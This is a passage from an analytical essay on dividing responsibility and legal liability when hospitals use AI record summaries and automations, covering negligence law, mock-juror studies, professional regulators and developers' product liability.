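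For every type of warning on a shared screen, a hospital has to settle five things in advance. With the potassium result, the rules might look like this (the times are only illustrations):

- **Who watches:** the nurse in charge of the ward, on every shift, even though many others can see the result.
- **Who escalates:** the same nurse, although anyone else who notices the result should speak up.
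- **To whom:** the doctor covering the ward at that hour, and a named senior doctor if there is no reply.
- **By when:** a call within 10 minutes, and a second call 10 minutes later.
- **Who closes the matter:** the doctor who treats the patient and records what happened.

An alert should stay on the list after someone opens it. In the Houston system, an alert disappeared as soon as someone clicked on it, whether or not that person did anything about it.

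A live view also makes it harder to work out afterwards who knew what, because the summary a doctor read at two o'clock may have changed by five. Coeckelbergh argues that nobody can assign responsibility properly without a record of what happened. Hospitals therefore need to save what the user saw as well as the data behind it.

### Two hypothetical errors in Stanford's transfer automation

One of Stanford's seven automations looks for patients who could move to Sequoia, a unit for people who need less intensive care. According to Shah and colleagues, it spares staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day, which used to take case managers about four hours, or two minutes per chart. Stanford counts 1,700 transfers a year, or about five a day. It values the staff time saved at about $100,000 a year and the extra revenue from the freed beds at $2.4 million or more.

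Shah and colleagues give no performance figure for this automation, because Stanford introduced it before consistently collecting staff feedback on such tools. The two patients below and the harms they suffer are invented.

Suppose the automated system wrongly lists an 82-year-old woman recovering from pneumonia for transfer. Staff noted yesterday that she was stable, but a nurse recorded overnight that she needed more oxygen. A case manager phones the physician, who approves the transfer without opening the chart. Staff at the new unit check on her less often. She gets worse during the night, and treatment starts several hours late.

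The physician had the authority to stop the transfer and could have found the oxygen reading in a minute or two, so she bears much of the responsibility. The case manager couldn't judge whether the patient was stable, but he should have mentioned the reading if it was on his screen. The hospital could have required a check of the latest observations before any transfer. The developers may have left nurses' overnight readings out of the automation's data. All of them could say they expected someone else to catch the error, but that is no better an excuse than saying someone else would have made it.

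Now suppose the automation wrongly leaves out a man who is recovering well from a hip operation, because it misreads an old note about intravenous drugs. He stays in the main hospital, and a sicker patient waits nine hours in the emergency department for a bed. His physician could have suggested a transfer, but nothing prompted her to. Nobody at the bedside approved leaving him out, and the patient who waited will probably never learn why.

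Individual staff would almost never notice this error, because if five of 120 patients move each day, the man looks like the other 115. Only the hospital can find such cases, by having someone read a sample of the charts that the automation passed over. Reading ten charts a day would take 20 minutes, at two minutes each. The check would still be rough, because a month's sample of 300 charts could contain no missed patients even if the true rate were about 1%, or roughly one missed patient a day.

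### Four ways to divide responsibility

One option is to hold the clinician fully responsible, which gives a harmed patient an obvious person to ask. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study, some participants feared that shared accountability would leave patients unsure who was responsible for their care. Many clinicians accept this responsibility. One physician interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected to remain responsible even if the system had made the decision.

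But the clinician can't be held accountable for the man with the new hip, because she had no decision to check. It's also unclear whether more responsibility makes clinicians more careful. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 96 physicians to four groups, each of which diagnosed ten written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Each group had only 24 physicians, and they faced no real patients or lawsuits, so the threat of real blame might have more effect.

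One option is to assign all responsibility to the hospital. The hospital chose the automation, decided how many people would check its output, and receives the money from the freed beds. It is also the only party that could discover both kinds of error across thousands of patients. One clinician in the focus groups said that if a model breaks six months after launch and the hospital hasn't been monitoring it, the hospital is accountable. This allocation works well for the missed patient but badly for the woman with pneumonia, because the physician who never opened her chart would bear no responsibility.

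A UK doctor quoted in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* asked how much of the blame for wrong AI advice should fall on developers when the doctor signs the orders. There is a good case for giving developers a large share, because they can prevent an error for every user at once. When Duke's team instructed Scout to copy doses word for word, it protected far more patients than any one careful doctor could. But developers don't decide how many nurses are on duty or whether a doctor opens the chart. In *Tech at warp speed* (Physicians Practice, 2026), the legal scholar Sara Gerke said that surgeons in focus groups were very sceptical of holding manufacturers liable without a clear defect. At Stanford, the hospital built the tool, so assigning all responsibility to the developer would mostly mean assigning it to the hospital.

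**By task and control.** Each party could instead answer for what it controlled and could have known. The physician would answer for approving the transfer unseen, and the hospital for never looking for missed patients. This approach fits the two conditions best and covers both errors. But it brings back the problem of many hands, because each party can argue that the fault lay in someone else's task. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about heart software, notes that many people recommend sharing responsibility with developers but few explain how to divide it.

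Dividing responsibility vaguely may be worse than not dividing it at all. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% of diagnoses right, about ten percentage points below the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely. Another group, who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, got 71.7% right. Such reminders would help less with summaries, because users often have no view of their own that could conflict with the summary.

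Dividing responsibility by task still seems the best of the four, provided the hospital does it before launch and names the people responsible. Someone must own each automation and know how often it fails. Patients also each need one clinician who will explain what happened, even if the fault was elsewhere. Coeckelbergh argues that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it, and a harmed patient shouldn't have to work out which department to ask.

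One party's responsibility also does not reduce another's. The physician who failed to open the chart is just as responsible even though the hospital failed to test the automation. Compensation is different because it is a definite sum, so when one party pays more, the others pay less.

### A duty to check without the time to check

Stanford tells ChatEHR users to verify its output before using it for decisions. Shah and colleagues warn that people may check less as they get used to the tool. Their warning is an objection to giving clinicians and coordinators any duty to check.

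People can be at fault for not checking an AI summary only if they were able to check it. Checking takes time, access to the sources and the skill to recognise an error. A summary tool may weaken that skill, and the hospital may fill the time the tool saves with other work. If staff still have the same duty to check, it is unfair to those who take it seriously, and the rest will click "approve" without checking. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* calls oversight superficial when the professional lacks training, time, access to information or the authority to challenge the output.

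Matthias saw a version of this problem in software that diagnoses lung cancer. The software was meant for places without experts, so the obvious safeguard of having an expert verify every diagnosis was not available. He wrote that the machines would be unnecessary if each one could have an expert to check it.

The usual reply is that professionals may decline to rely on the tool. A physician who has no time to check a transfer can refuse to approve it, and knowing that she hasn't checked it is a reason to refuse. She also doesn't have to repeat all the tool's work. At Stanford, rereading all 120 charts would take the full four hours, but checking only the five patients who move would take 50 minutes, even at ten minutes each.

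So the objection is weak for patients the automation lists but strong for those it leaves out. A physician can reasonably be expected to open one chart before moving a patient. But to find everyone the automation missed, staff would have to redo the work it replaced.

People must also be able to decline in practice. A senior physician can usually delay a transfer, but a coordinator with a daily target and a manager asking about beds may not feel able to. New staff who have never put a file together by hand may not realise they can't check one. If a hospital sets a workload that leaves no time for checking, it can foresee that people won't check, and most of the responsibility for what they miss moves to the hospital. Stanford may be able to avoid this, since Shah and colleagues say the four hours don't translate directly into additional work.

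The table divides responsibility by task and control, on the assumption that a party's duties shrink if it doesn't get what the last column lists.

| Party | Duties | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who decides | Check the facts that the decision depends on; ask the patient; delay or refuse if checking is impossible; explain the decision; report errors | Time, access to the sources, and freedom to decline without penalty |
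| Care coordinator | Check that the file is complete for the task; pass on clinical facts outside her authority; hold the transfer or discharge until someone responds; hand over open problems at the end of a shift | Authority to pause, a named contact at every hour, and access to the records the task requires |
| Hospital | Test each tool on its own patients, including those the tool leaves out; name an owner for each automation; assign who watches, escalates and closes; arrange cover; save what users saw; stop a tool that fails | Error reports from staff, and test results and warnings from developers |
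| Team that builds the tool, inside or outside the hospital | Test for omissions as well as false statements; show dates, sources and what the search left out; fix faults and tell users about them | Error reports and examples from the hospital |
| Company that supplies the language model | Disclose known weaknesses; give notice before changing or withdrawing a model | Information about how hospitals use the model |

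## When a clinician or hospital is negligent

A hospital can divide responsibility for an AI tool in advance, but a court does so only after a patient has been harmed, by asking whether each defendant was negligent. As of December 2026, no court in the United States or England is known to have decided a negligence claim over an AI summary of a patient's record. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases, many of them about paper charts and inexperienced staff.

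The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is one of the few decisions about medical software and a patient's death. A clinic had licensed a heart-screening program. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, clinic staff entered test results, the software generated a report, and a physician used his own judgement to plan treatment. After Joshua Sampson died, his estate sued the developer, the clinic and two doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Because the case concerned a screening report, it gives little guidance on how carefully a doctor must check a summary of ten years of notes.

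Some people have sued AI companies directly. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) describes one such claim, over advice a chatbot gave to a member of the public.

### The four parts of a claim

In the hypothetical pneumonia case, a physician approved an 82-year-old woman's transfer without opening her chart and so missed a nurse's note that the patient needed more oxygen. To win compensation, the patient would have to prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

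Duty is easy to establish, because doctors and hospitals owe their patients reasonable care. Breach means falling below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonable practitioner in the same circumstances.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two cases that English courts mainly use to judge whether a clinician breached their duty of care. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs. The doctors were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Even if many doctors approved transfers without looking at the latest observations, a judge could find the practice indefensible.

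In the United States, malpractice is mostly governed by state law, and juries usually decide claims that reach trial. Jurors traditionally compare a physician's conduct with what physicians customarily do, but in some states they now compare it with what a reasonable physician would do. In England, a judge decides alone. Both systems rely heavily on expert witnesses.

Causation is often harder to prove than breach. In the English case of *Barnett* (1969), a hospital doctor refused to examine a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea containing arsenic. The doctor was negligent, but the watchman's widow lost her case because he would have died even if treated. The woman with pneumonia must likewise show that she would probably have avoided the injury if the physician had opened the chart.

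English and American law can differ when negligence only reduces a patient's chances. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late cancer diagnosis reduced an English patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost his case because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Many American states allow some claims for a lost chance. In Massachusetts, the family of a patient who died after the same reduction could recover 17% of the full compensation, the difference between the two chances.

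A claim over the missing transfusion history could also fail on causation. Hospitals routinely test transplant candidates for the antibodies that a transfusion can cause, so the patient would need an expert to say that the team would have tested further, or chosen another donor, if it had known his history.

Finally, a negligence claim requires harm. If a doctor relies on a false summary but the patient is not harmed, the court has nothing to compensate.

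### Relying on a wrong summary

Current American malpractice law holds physicians accountable for their decisions whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). But a wrong AI summary doesn't prove negligence, because reasonable doctors rely every day on laboratory reports and colleagues' letters, some of which are wrong.

Berz argues that an English doctor who relies on an AI tool endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues national clinical guidance, normally acts reasonably. This defence is weaker if the doctor ignores the tool's stated limits, uses it for an unsuitable patient, or overlooks conflicting clinical evidence. If a mistake could kill the patient and the tool gives no intelligible reason for its answer, the doctor may need to investigate further.

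Her article covers diagnostic AI and excludes GPT-style summaries, so applying it to ChatEHR or Scout takes some inference. She considers reliance riskier when a tool mainly saves time, as summary tools do, than when it improves diagnosis, which suggests that users of summaries would get less protection. Stanford also tells users to verify ChatEHR's output before acting on it, and a patient's lawyer would surely show that instruction to the jury.

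A doctor who argues that nobody could have predicted the particular mistake has a weak defence, because English law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Stanford has published its average number of unsupported claims per summary, which suggests that this kind of error is foreseeable. A better defence is that the risk was small and that checking everything would have done patients more harm than good.

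Lawyers and doctors still disagree about how to judge a doctor who had no time to check an AI summary. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that such a doctor could take the blame for a workflow the hospital designed. No court has decided how many citations a doctor must open, or whether she may rely on a summary that gives no sign that information is missing.

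### Ignoring a correct warning

If an AI summary correctly states that a patient is allergic to penicillin and the doctor prescribes it anyway, the case is close to ordinary negligence. The allergy is a recorded fact, and it matters little whether the doctor ignored it on paper or in the summary.

Negligence is harder to judge when the software makes a prediction. If it rates a patient as likely to deteriorate and the doctor disagrees, the doctor may have good reasons and still turn out to be wrong. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to defer to a machine that outperforms the average doctor.

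One of her reasons is that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient. Doctors also often can't tell whether the data used to train the tool included people like their patient. If the law required everyone to follow the tool, patients in groups it handles badly could be harmed even if average results improved.

Berz would expect a doctor to engage with AI advice only if using the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, a recognised body has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. If so, a doctor who departs from the advice should have a reason, much as she would for departing from a national guideline. Berz thinks ordinary professional custom could eventually replace formal endorsement.

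Froomkin and colleagues (2019), quoted by Berz, take the opposing view that malpractice law will require the use of superior machines in some areas of diagnosis. A tool's higher average accuracy still matters when a doctor disagrees with it. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, with the tool right in 18% and the doctor in 8%, so the tool will be right in about 69% of disagreements. A doctor who always overrode it would usually be wrong, but she would be right nearly a third of the time, so a disagreement alone can't show that she was careless.

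Berz's requirement that doctors understand the AI's recommendation is also open to challenge, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. She answers that drugs have to pass clear tests of safety and effectiveness, while the standards for AI are less developed. Her answer would be weaker if AI tools had to pass similarly demanding trials. No court has ruled on her proposed conditions.

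### How mock jurors judge doctors

Because courts have decided so few cases, researchers have tested how members of the public judge hypothetical ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from 1,356. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less risk of liability.

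Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German adults and German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Participants | Followed AI, standard dose | Followed AI, unusual dose | Rejected AI, standard dose | Rejected AI, unusual dose |
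|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The Americans gave the best ratings to doctors who followed AI advice to give standard care. Among doctors who gave the same dose, those who followed the AI were rated higher than those who rejected its advice, by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose it was. The two studies recruited different people, so this drop may not mean attitudes changed. In 2023, Americans judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally reasonable, so rejecting such advice doesn't seem to protect a doctor much.

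Researchers at Brown University studied how people judge radiologists who miss an abnormality on a scan. They randomly assigned 652 people to versions of a case about a brain bleed and 682 to versions of a case about lung cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The table gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient or family.

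| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI warning made the radiologist look worse, and information about the AI's errors reduced this effect, though less clearly in the cancer case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right. Error rates could instead make a doctor who relied on a wrong summary look worse, because they would show that she should have checked it.

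The radiologist's workflow also affected whether people sided with the patient. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had found. When he had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had read it first without AI and then again with it. To get similar protection, a doctor using a record summary would have to read the chart first, which would use up most of the time the summary saves.

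These results are a rough guide to American trials. The participants read short scenarios alone, without hearing rival experts or discussing the case as a jury, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The results may be of little use for England, where no jury hears these claims. None of the experiments involved a summary of a patient's record.

### Leaving a source unopened

A doctor can be negligent for missing a fact that a reasonable doctor would have found, so courts could expect more of doctors as records become easier to search. *E-Health Hazards* (Hoffman and Podgurski, 2009) and *Medical Malpractice Liability in the Age of Electronic Health Records* (Mangalmurti, Murtagh and Mello, 2010) discussed this risk long before hospitals used LLMs. EHRs gave doctors far more information, and so more chances to overlook something. When hospitals exchange records, the same argument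 can extend to notes from another institution.

In an American case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula that helps to show where such a duty might end. He wrote that someone is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar considerations without doing the calculation. In malpractice cases, courts depend more on expert evidence about good practice.

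Suppose a physician's time costs $3 a minute and opening the patient's latest observations before a transfer takes two minutes, so B is $6. If not looking would lead to a $100,000 injury in one transfer in 1,000, P × L is $100, so she should look. Reading the patient's whole history for two hours would cost $360, but would be worth only $10 if it prevented one more such injury in every 10,000 transfers. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a court might expect her to open one important note but not read the whole record.

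Software changes the calculation by making a search cheaper. Half an hour of a doctor's time spent looking for an old transfusion would cost $90, while a Scout search of the full history costs the hospital about $1.50. A transplant team that never ran the Scout search would therefore have trouble explaining why. But the team couldn't treat an empty result as proof that no transfusion took place, especially if the search excluded scanned pages.

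A patient would have the strongest case if a doctor made an irreversible decision based on a sentence without opening the source cited beside it, and the weakest if the doctor missed an old outside document that the system never displayed. Courts have not yet decided how far the duty to check records extends between these extremes. A very broad duty would conflict with privacy rules, because staff should open only the records they need for their work.

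### Not using the system at all

Doctors who don't use AI still have to know the facts that a reasonable doctor would know. If a doctor finds the transfusion by reading the chart, it doesn't matter that she never opened Scout. If she misses it, the patient can argue that the doctor searched badly without proving that all doctors must use AI.

A separate duty to use the tool would probably depend on how common it becomes. David Simon, a law professor, told Physicians Practice that not using AI becomes a breach only once enough doctors in the field have adopted it, which he expects to happen gradually, specialty by specialty. By July 2026, ChatEHR had about half as many active users as people eligible at its launch, so the tool is common at Stanford but far from universal.

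But failing to use a precaution can be negligent even if few others have adopted it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. English courts have similarly examined why doctors didn't use an available diagnostic test when the possible harm was serious.

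Berz proposes that doctors in England should be required to use an AI tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and its developers have disclosed enough about its purpose, data and limits. A doctor who didn't use such a tool would need a reason beyond general unease about AI, such as a patient unlike those it was designed for. No court is known to have found a doctor negligent merely for not using an AI summary tool.

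### What the logs can prove

An audit trail is an automatic record of who opened or changed each part of a patient's chart, and when. American privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to give a patient's lawyers the audit trail of his record. A patient could plausibly ask on the same basis for the prompts a clinician gave an AI system, the answers it returned, and the citations the clinician opened.

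Such logs could help either side. In the invented pneumonia case, they might show that the physician approved the transfer eight seconds after the case manager sent it and never opened the oxygen reading. But if another doctor had asked Scout whether a patient had ever had a transfusion, selected the full history, and received a wrong answer, her log would show that she had asked the right question. It could also shift scrutiny to the hospital, especially if staff had reported the same fault before.

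A click is weak evidence of what someone read or thought. A doctor can open a citation without reading it, and she may have learned the same fact from the patient or a colleague's screen. If hospitals and courts treat clicks as proof of care, doctors may start opening every source just to protect themselves.

Berz argues that courts could also draw conclusions against a hospital that failed to keep AI records it had a duty to preserve. She describes two English cases about missing evidence. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, and the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably as a result. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), a missing call log did not count against the defendant because he had no duty to keep it.

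The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its logs for at least six months. This may not be long enough for a negligence claim, since patients in England usually have three years to sue from the injury or from when they learned of it. American rules on lost evidence vary, but in federal courts a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Hospitals that want to defend their staff therefore have good reason to save the summary each user saw, along with the software version and search settings.

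### Nurses and coordinators

The law judges coordinators by the standard of their own job, not a doctor's. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would have to wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable, judging the receptionist by what a competent, well-informed person in her job would have said. By the same reasoning, a transplant coordinator should know which documents a file needs but isn't expected to interpret a heart scan.

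English law makes little allowance for beginners. In *Wilsher* (1987), the Court of Appeal tied the standard of care to the post a doctor holds rather than the doctor's experience, though a junior who asks a senior for help may have done enough. If courts applied this to coordinators, someone who had never put a file together by hand could not use her lack of practice as a defence. But one judge said that a health authority might be negligent if it failed to provide staff with enough skill. A hospital whose coordinators had never learned to put files together by hand could therefore be negligent too.

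Nurses may also have to speak up. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a teenager lost part of his leg after a doctor put the leg in a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find the hospital negligent because its nurses had not checked the leg often enough or alerted the administration. A nurse who sees a dangerous potassium result on a shared screen can't prescribe treatment, but she could breach her own duty if she tells no one.

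Most coordinators are employees, so the employer would usually pay any compensation. No known court ruling establishes how much a coordinator may rely on an AI summary.

### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital can be liable without having done anything wrong itself. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work. Many American doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital may still have to pay if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for it. NHS trusts normally pay for negligence by their doctors and nurses. Software isn't an employee, so this rule doesn't make a hospital pay for every AI error. Berz notes that the legal scholar Phillip Morgan has proposed a statute that would extend vicarious liability to AI in England.

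Hospitals can also be negligent in their own right. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court gave hospitals four duties: to keep facilities and equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and enforce adequate rules. Not every state accepts this doctrine in full, but it fits AI tools fairly well. A hospital could breach these duties by buying a tool without testing it on its own patients, by failing to train staff, or by leaving a faulty tool running. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Physicians Practice that hospitals face liability if they fail to vet and oversee AI properly.

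A hospital could also breach its duty of care through how it configures the system. If a transplant team missed an old transfusion because Scout searches only the last two years by default, the patient's lawyers would compare the injury with the money saved by that limit, at most about $1.50 per search. Duke could reply that users can enter earlier dates by hand and that most tasks don't need old records. A court might accept this for a routine follow-up visit but not for a transplant file, where the need for old records is obvious.

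Patients harmed by an automation's omission would have more trouble suing. In the fictional Sequoia case, the software failed to list a man who was ready to move, and a sicker patient waited nine hours for a bed. She would have to learn of the error, then prove that she would have been given the man's bed and that getting it sooner would probably have prevented her injury. Hospitals may therefore face little legal pressure to look for errors that only they can find.

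Public opinion could lead to more claims against hospitals that use AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes experiments in which people blamed a hospital more, and were more willing to sue it, when an injury involved AI than when it involved only a doctor. The effect was weaker when the doctor actively combined the AI's output with an independent assessment. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Johns Hopkins researchers found people held physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. These results are compatible because AI could increase the blame on a hospital even if people still blame the doctor most.

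### Professional regulators

A medical board or nursing council can discipline a licence holder even if no patient was injured, because its job is to protect the public, not to award compensation. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical boards, advised that physicians who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its output. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

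The rules are less specific for nurses. The UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council makes them accountable for tasks they delegate, but this rule covers delegation to people, not software. The American Nurses Association, which has no power over licences, stated in its 2015 code of ethics that nurses remain accountable when technology fails. Some care coordinators hold no professional licence, so only their employer can discipline them.

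American guidance is still changing. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), the Federation convened a group in October 2026 to develop recommendations for boards that oversee clinical AI. California also passed a law that year requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI. The law puts a duty on the organisations that set clinicians' workload, and medical boards usually can't discipline those organisations.

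### Proposals to change who pays

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy of seeking laws to shield physicians from more of these claims when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants to protect physicians who use AI as intended if a faulty product injures a patient. Under the policy, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors. The AMA argues that doctors may be unable to verify whether a tool had complete laboratory results or an up-to-date diagnosis.

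This argument is strong when a doctor had no access to the missing data, but weaker when she could have opened the note in a minute. If the shield covered both doctors, it would reduce the incentive to check. It could also leave patients without compensation unless another party was clearly liable. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has raised similar concerns. It warned that doctors and the NHS could face lawsuits over AI errors unless the rules change, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

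Enterprise liability would make the hospital or health system, rather than individual clinicians, pay for negligence in its care. Abraham and Weiler proposed a version for American hospitals in 1994. A patient would not have to work out whether the doctor, the coordinator or the search settings caused the injury. The organisation that controls staffing and software would also have a financial reason to improve both. The NHS already works partly this way, because its trusts pay for their employees' negligence.

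Critics of enterprise liability worry that clinicians would take less care if they no longer faced lawsuits, though employers and regulators could still discipline them. Doctors might lose independence, because a hospital that pays for their mistakes has a reason to control how they work. Small hospitals could struggle with the cost, and a patient whose care involved several organisations would still need to know which one to sue. Patients would also still have to prove negligence unless the law changed that rule too.

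A no-fault scheme would remove the need to prove negligence. New Zealand has compensated people for injuries through a public scheme since 1974, and in return they generally can't sue for those injuries. Virginia and Florida have narrower schemes for some severe birth injuries. Berz suggests lawmakers could consider targeted no-fault compensation for AI-related harm where the software makes fault too difficult to establish. She also mentions proportionate liability, in which each party pays according to its share of responsibility.

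No-fault schemes may compensate more people, so they can cost more, and they put less direct financial pressure on whoever made the mistake. They also have to define which injuries qualify for compensation. A patient who received the wrong dose because of an AI summary might qualify easily. But if the summary left out a symptom and a cancer diagnosis came three months late, someone would still have to decide how much of the harm came from the delay and how much from the cancer. A scheme limited to AI would raise another problem, because a patient harmed by a missing fact in an AI summary could get compensation while one harmed by the same omission in a doctor's letter would still have to prove negligence.

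## Developers' liability, regulation and contracts

A patient harmed by a wrong AI summary may also be able to sue the company that made the software. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, and in its strict form the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. This law is hard to apply to AI summaries because a clinician usually stands between the software and the patient, and courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

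### Claims against the maker

In the United States, patients who sue over software mostly allege a defective design or a failure to warn. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* describes a common test for defective design. The patient must show that the harm was foreseeable, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that alternative. A maker fails to warn if it doesn't tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about.

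If a company sells a summary tool that can't read scanned pages, a transplant team may miss an old transfusion recorded on one. An injured patient could argue that the company should have added a line to each summary listing the documents the tool had not searched. If the company knew about this limitation and never told the hospital, the patient could also claim failure to warn. For both claims, the patient would have to show that the team would have acted differently with the added line or the warning, and that this would have prevented the injury.

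Under the alternative-design test, the court decides whether the maker made a reasonable choice, so in practice the test is close to negligence. But the court focuses on the product, so the patient doesn't need to find out which engineer made a mistake.

American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which leaves a patient with an ordinary negligence claim against the developer. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about its design, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) reports that the case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and it concerned a chatbot that talked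 directly to the public rather than a tool for clinicians.

A defect in clinical software can be hard to prove. *Machine learning in medicine* describes a 2018 case in which a doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that software had recommended, and the patient died. The doctor and the software company won at first because the court decided that the patient's medical expert knew too little about programming. An appeal court reversed that decision.

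### Warning the clinician instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, drug makers in the United States usually meet their duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. The doctrine protects the maker only if the warning was adequate, and in its classic form it is a defense against failure-to-warn claims, not claims about a dangerous design.

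Etkin and Joralemon argue that the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect a developer whose AI works inside the EHR and advises a clinician. If the AI advises a patient directly, no clinician is there to pass on the developer's warning, so the reason for the protection disappears. A hospital that sent unreviewed AI summaries to patients' phones would therefore expose the developer to more claims.

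Some scholars doubt that the doctrine suits AI, even when a clinician is involved. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* points out that it assumes the doctor is well placed to judge a product's risks for a particular patient. But when a language model invents a convincing chain of evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect the fault. *Beyond Automation* makes a similar point about systems that clinicians can't realistically verify and oversight that depends on arrangements they don't control.

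This objection is stronger when a record summary omits something than when it states something false. A doctor can check a statement against the cited note, but a general warning that the summary may be incomplete gives her little to act on.

A warning to "verify everything" may also be inadequate if the developer knows about a particular fault. Duke's team found that Scout sometimes added up doses wrongly when doctors had written them in prose, and fixed this before clinical use. A company that found the same fault and gave users only a general instruction to verify would have a weak defence.

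The doctrine is even less certain for coordinators. Courts developed it for people who can prescribe, but a coordinator can't change a treatment in response to a warning. If the developer trains only the coordinator, the physician who relies on the coordinator's file may never learn about the tool's limits. No court is known to have decided whether such training would be a sufficient warning.

### The FDA's four criteria

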